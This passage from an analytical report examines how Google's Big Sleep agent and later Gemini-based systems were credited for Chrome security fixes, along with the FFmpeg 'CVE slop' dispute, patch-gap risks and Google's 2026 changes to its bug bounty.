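The wording of the credits changed at the end of 2025, first to "Chrome" and then to "Google". Most of the 370 security fixes in Chrome 151 are credited as "Reported by Google", and Big Sleep does not appear in the credit for any bug rated Critical or High in that release.

The agent was still in use, since Groß describes it running every day on V8. Some of the V8 bugs that Google credited to itself in 2026 may therefore be Big Sleep's. Others could come from Fuzzilli, from the Chrome team's newer AI system or from employees reading code. The Chrome 151 notes include a Medium-rated Autofill bug "Reported by Google" on 26 August 2021, nearly two years before Project Naptime began, so counting all these credits as AI discoveries would overstate the total.

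Google does not seem to have explained the change. Neither Bawa's *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (2026) nor Bawa's *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (2026) mentions it, although the second discusses the growing number of bugs that AI models find. The Chrome team's July article mentions plans to write the release notes automatically and a practice of disclosing every security bug that reaches the stable channel, including those found internally. Google may have made the change because one general label suits both and avoids deciding which of several tools deserved the credit, but this is only a guess.

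The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that Apple had also credited Big Sleep with five flaws in WebKit, the engine of its Safari browser. Apple's *About the security content of Safari 26.2* (2025) lists two more, one credited jointly with the researcher Nan Wang. Apple has no obvious interest in promoting a Google product, so these credits are independent evidence that Big Sleep's reports led to real fixes. But they are no better than Chrome's credits as evidence of how much the agent did alone, because Apple may know only who sent the report.

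## How did defenders read the credits, and what did 2026 add?

Government security agencies treated the releases with Big Sleep's fixes as ordinary updates to install. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Google Chrome security advisory (AV25-520)* (2025) appeared three days after Google fixed the first Chrome bug credited to the agent. It lists the affected versions and encourages people to update, but doesn't mention AI or any individual bug.

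Two more agencies issued alerts about the November update, which fixed a Big Sleep bug and an exploited one, but neither alert mentions AI. NHS Digital's *Google Releases Security Update for Chrome* (2025), written for England's health service, lists both bugs and notes an exploit for CVE-2025-13223. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Zero-Day Vulnerability in Google Chrome* (2025) covers only the exploited bug.

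That is a sensible way to write an alert, because an administrator with a queue of updates needs to know how serious a bug is and whether attackers are using it, and the advice is the same whoever found it. Severity did get attention. The United Arab Emirates' Cyber Security Council issued a notice, *Critical Vulnerability in Google Chrome* (2025), the day after Google fixed CVE-2025-9478, the one Big Sleep bug rated Critical.

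### The press and the 9.8 score

The security press focused on Big Sleep's role in finding the bugs, except when there was a real attack to report. Paganini (2025) named the agent in the headline *Google fixed Chrome flaw found by Big Sleep AI*, although the bug, CVE-2025-9132, was a High-rated V8 flaw of a kind that Google fixes regularly. A week later, Hackread's *Google Big Sleep AI Tool Finds Critical Chrome Vulnerability* (2025) credited CVE-2025-9478 to an "autonomous agent" rather than human researchers, though it added that people at Google verified the bug. In November, The Hacker News (2025) led with a bug that attackers had exploited and mentioned the one Big Sleep found only towards the end.

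Hackread also wrote that CVE-2025-9478 had a CVSS severity score of 9.8. The published score is 8.8, which Rapid7 (2025) lists with the assumptions behind it. One of those assumptions is that the victim has to do something, in this case open a crafted web page. Changing only that assumption gives 9.8, so somebody may have mistakenly scored the bug as if it needed no action from the user. The Chrome team's Critical rating cannot explain the 9.8 either, because scoring the bug as a sandbox escape gives 9.6.

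The higher score then spread. Someone posted the Hackread article on Reddit, and an automated system at the security company OffSeq turned the post into a threat report. *Google Big Sleep AI Detection Tool Finds Critical 9.8 Chrome Vulnerability* treats the bug as unpatched and suggests that European organisations restrict Chrome or temporarily switch browsers. Google had released the fix two days earlier. The gap between 8.8 and 9.8 matters little in practice, because either score calls for a prompt update, but anyone who followed OffSeq's advice would have restricted or replaced Chrome when they could have updated it.

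### Google's reading, and FFmpeg's

Google presented the agent as an advantage for defenders. In July 2025, Walker called such agents "a game changer" that would free security teams to work on more complex threats. He wrote this four weeks before the first Chrome credit, so it was a forecast based on SQLite and a few other finds. Google fixed all thirteen Chrome bugs without reporting an attack on any of them, which supports part of his forecast. It is harder to judge whether the agent freed up anyone's time without knowing how many false reports people had to read.

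Walker also called the agent's work on open-source projects a "major win" for security. Some maintainers of those projects disagreed. The best-known dispute was over FFmpeg, media software where Big Sleep had found some of its 20 open-source bugs. Firefox, YouTube and Chrome use FFmpeg, and volunteers write almost all of it.

The bug was in FFmpeg's decoder for LucasArts Smush, a video format from 1990s computer games. It affected the first 10 to 20 frames of the 1995 game *Rebel Assault II*, according to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*. FFmpeg's developers fixed it but called the report "CVE slop". They asked whether it was fair for trillion-dollar companies to use AI to "find security issues in people's hobby code" and then expect volunteers to fix them. In a statement of 17 October 2025 that TechSpot reproduced, they said they took security extremely seriously,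 "but fixes are written by volunteers".

Google's disclosure policy added to the pressure. Within a week of reporting a bug, Google publicly announces that it has found one, and it discloses the details after 90 days whether or not there is a fix.

There is still a reasonable case for reporting the bug. Even if no one plays the game anymore, a malicious file in the old format may be enough for an attack if the victim's software passes it to the faulty decoder. Disclosure deadlines also have a purpose, since some vendors would otherwise leave a reported flaw unfixed for years. "Slop" is an odd word for a report that FFmpeg's own developers accepted and acted on.

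But the developers' main complaint was about who does the work, and an accurate bug report does not address that. AI makes it much easier to find flaws in obscure code. If the finder sends no patch, a volunteer still has to understand the report, then write and test a fix, perhaps for a format that hardly anyone uses. A company that can produce such reports in bulk can easily take up all of a small project's time.

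This objection is much weaker for the thirteen Chrome bugs. Google runs V8 and ANGLE and employs engineers to maintain them, so it pays for both the search and the repair. If the agent had wasted people's time, most of them would have worked for Google. The exceptions are the makers of other Chromium-based browsers, such as Microsoft Edge, who have to ship the same fixes. Rapid7 dates Microsoft's notice for CVE-2025-9478 two days after Google's release.

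The objection arises again as Google searches more of Chrome. The browser and its related projects have more than 2,300 third-party dependencies, about 1,700 of which reach users in some form, according to Google's Chrome Security Team. The team wrote in July 2026 that Google had joined other donors in giving $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega, a project that helps maintainers respond to vulnerability reports. Google was also a founding member of Akrites, which is meant to give maintainers a central clearinghouse for such reports and a team to help with incidents. Both address the workload that FFmpeg complained about, though donating to a shared fund does not supply a patch with each report.

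### What Google reported in July 2026

The Chrome team's account of 30 July 2026 makes the 2025 credits look like an early stage of a much larger effort. The team describes Big Sleep's 2025 work in one sentence, about the bugs in V8 and the graphics code. In early 2026, the team built a separate system around Google's Gemini models to search the rest of Chrome.

One of the new system's finds was a sandbox escape that had been in the code for more than 13 years. An attacker who had already taken over a renderer process could have used it to make the main browser process read files on the user's computer. Fuzzers probably had little chance of detecting a bug like this, because a program that returns the wrong file does not necessarily crash. Big Sleep already had thirteen credits, but the team wrote that for many of its members, this find "cemented the potential" of AI for finding vulnerabilities.

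Parts of the design resemble Naptime and Big Sleep. The team runs its models over the same code several times because their answers vary between runs. It also gives them Chrome's past CVEs and full commit history, which should help them find variants of old bugs. One newer element is a second agent that criticises the first one's findings, using files in which Chrome's developers describe which parts of the program should not trust each other. The team still uses fuzzing, which it considers especially effective for bugs that arise from interactions between distant parts of the code.

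Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, the figure that drew the most attention. The previous 23 major versions had 1,036 combined, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google* (2026). The average rose from 45 per version to 536, about twelve times as many. Differences in counting may explain some of the increase. In its 2025 release notes, Google seems to have counted a group of internal fixes as one, and if the older totals come from those notes, they are too low.

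Some headlines gave AI all the credit, such as Shah's (2026) *Google says AI fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome*. The Chrome team claimed less, writing that language models were drafting candidate fixes for "most" vulnerabilities and that a developer reviews each fix. The total of 1,072 covers bugs from every source, including fuzzers, employees and outside researchers.

Big Sleep's share was probably small. Groß counted 45 actionable Big Sleep reports on V8 between April and September 2026. Even if Google had fixed all 45 in those two versions, they would make up about 4% of the 1,072 fixes. The agent also checks code outside V8, so its share could be higher, but the total certainly doesn't measure Big Sleep's work alone.

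In the release notes for Chrome 152, Google (2026) listed ten Critical bugs and credited itself with nine. Of those nine, three were in the code for Chromecast, three were in Aura, part of Chrome's user interface, and none were in V8 or ANGLE. This spread fits the team's account of a search across the whole browser.

Big Sleep's three ANGLE credits in 2025 were also a poor guide to how many bugs ANGLE contained. Google later credited itself with eight High-rated ANGLE bugs that it had reported on 19 and 20 July 2026. The notes do not name the tool that found them. Big Sleep may have missed these bugs in 2025, it may not have been run on that code, or some of the code may be new.

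Outside researchers reported all three High-rated V8 bugs in the same notes, even though Big Sleep was by then checking V8 every day. Big Sleep and CodeMender, a Google DeepMind agent that writes security fixes, now examine all new changes to Chrome's code every 24 hours. In May 2026 alone, the Chrome team wrote, the two agents blocked more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users, one of them critical. The team does not say how many of these Big Sleep found. Bugs caught this early never appear as credits, so Big Sleep could be more useful than in 2025 even if the notes don't name it.

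The number of fixes has since fallen, from 370 in the first release of Chrome 151 to 327 in Chrome 152 and 230 in Chrome 153. Google may be working through a backlog of old bugs that it will eventually clear. But it was also shortening its release cycle to a new major version every two weeks, which leaves less time for fixes to build up.

### The patch gap

Chrome's source code is public, so attackers can study a fix as soon as a developer adds it, work out what the bug was and attack people who don't have the update yet. The time between the public fix and its arrival on users' machines is called the patch gap. A fix normally takes weeks to get from the main code to the stable channel, although the Chrome team moves fixes for serious bugs across sooner.

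The gap means that a high rate of discovery also has a downside, because each of the 1,072 fixes was a hint to attackers. AI may help attackers read those hints faster. The Chrome team cited "fast-moving, AI-powered attacks" as its reason for testing two security releases a week instead of one.

The last part of the delay depends on the user. Chrome downloads updates automatically but has to restart to apply them, and many people leave it open for days. The team is working on a way to replace parts of the browser while it runs. Since Chrome 150, the Mac version has restarted by itself if an update is waiting and no windows are open. Until such measures cover everyone, following the agencies' advice to install the update is still the most useful response to a Big Sleep credit.

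The team estimates that checking, fixing, testing and releasing a patch takes one to two days, which is unlikely to be typical. Google reported the nine Critical bugs it found in Chrome 152 between 25 May and 9 July, and the same release notes include a bug reported on 18 August, so all nine seem to have waited at least 40 days, compared with 15 for CVE-2025-9478. Google may have fixed some of the nine earlier and listed them late, and a bug that only Google knows about is less urgent than one an outsider has found. Still, the comparison gives little support to the idea that AI had made every step faster by the summer of 2026.

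Another approach is to make whole types of bug harmless, so that it matters less who finds each one first. The Chrome team is extending its protections to ANGLE to guard against use-after-free bugs and out-of-bounds access, and adding checks for integer overflow where code calculates how much memory to reserve. Most of Big Sleep's thirteen bugs were of these or closely related types. For new components, the team wants to routinely use Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory-safety bugs by design.

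### More reports, smaller rewards

By March 2026, the Chrome team had received more bug reports than in the whole of 2025. That month, it changed its formatting rules for these reports, according to Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*. Later that spring, the base reward for a memory-safety bug in Chrome fell to $500, with more for bugs that are easier to reach or exploit, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. Researchers pointed out that some rewards were now a tenth of what they had been.

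Google paid an outside researcher $25,000 for a Critical use-after-free bug in ANGLE reported in March, and paid a different one $2,500 for a Critical use-after-free bug in WebGL reported in August. The new rates may not explain the whole difference, because the reports may also have differed in quality.

Google explained that AI had made long, detailed write-ups effortless to produce, while Google's own tools could now explain a bug and suggest a fix. It wanted short reports with proof that the bug exists. Google had applied much the same rule to its own model in 2024, in Project Naptime.

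Google was now in a position similar to FFmpeg's, receiving more AI-assisted reports than people could comfortably handle. In response, it began to "strongly" encourage researchers reporting most bugs in Android and Google devices to include a patch, as FFmpeg had wanted Google to do. It also temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its reward programme for open-source software, SecurityWeek (2026) reported. Unlike a volunteer project that receives reports unasked, Google could at least change the terms on which it paid for them.

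By 2026, government agencies had begun to write about AI. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, describes a surge of AI-assisted reports, many of which were poor in quality or covered bugs that attackers could not really use. None of the 2025 alerts from Canada, England and Singapore had mentioned AI.

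Google later reversed part of the cuts. On 13 October, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* that Google was quadrupling the base rates for memory-safety bugs, with a focus on complex ones. This suggests that Google still needed outsiders to find the harder bugs, as one would expect from the V8 credits in Chrome 152.

Some of those outsiders have their own AI systems. Google credited one bug in Chrome 152 as "Found by XBOW and triaged by Andrés Luksenberg", naming both a security company's AI tool and the person who checked its work. In October, The Hacker News reported that XBOW had also used a publicly available model to help build a Chrome exploit worth a $250,000 bounty (*Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain*, 2026). XBOW's work led to fixes, but an attacker with access to the same model would have had no reason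 to tell Google. The Chrome team's claim in July that the advantage remains "firmly with defenders" therefore depends on Google finding bugs and delivering fixes before attackers can exploit those bugs.
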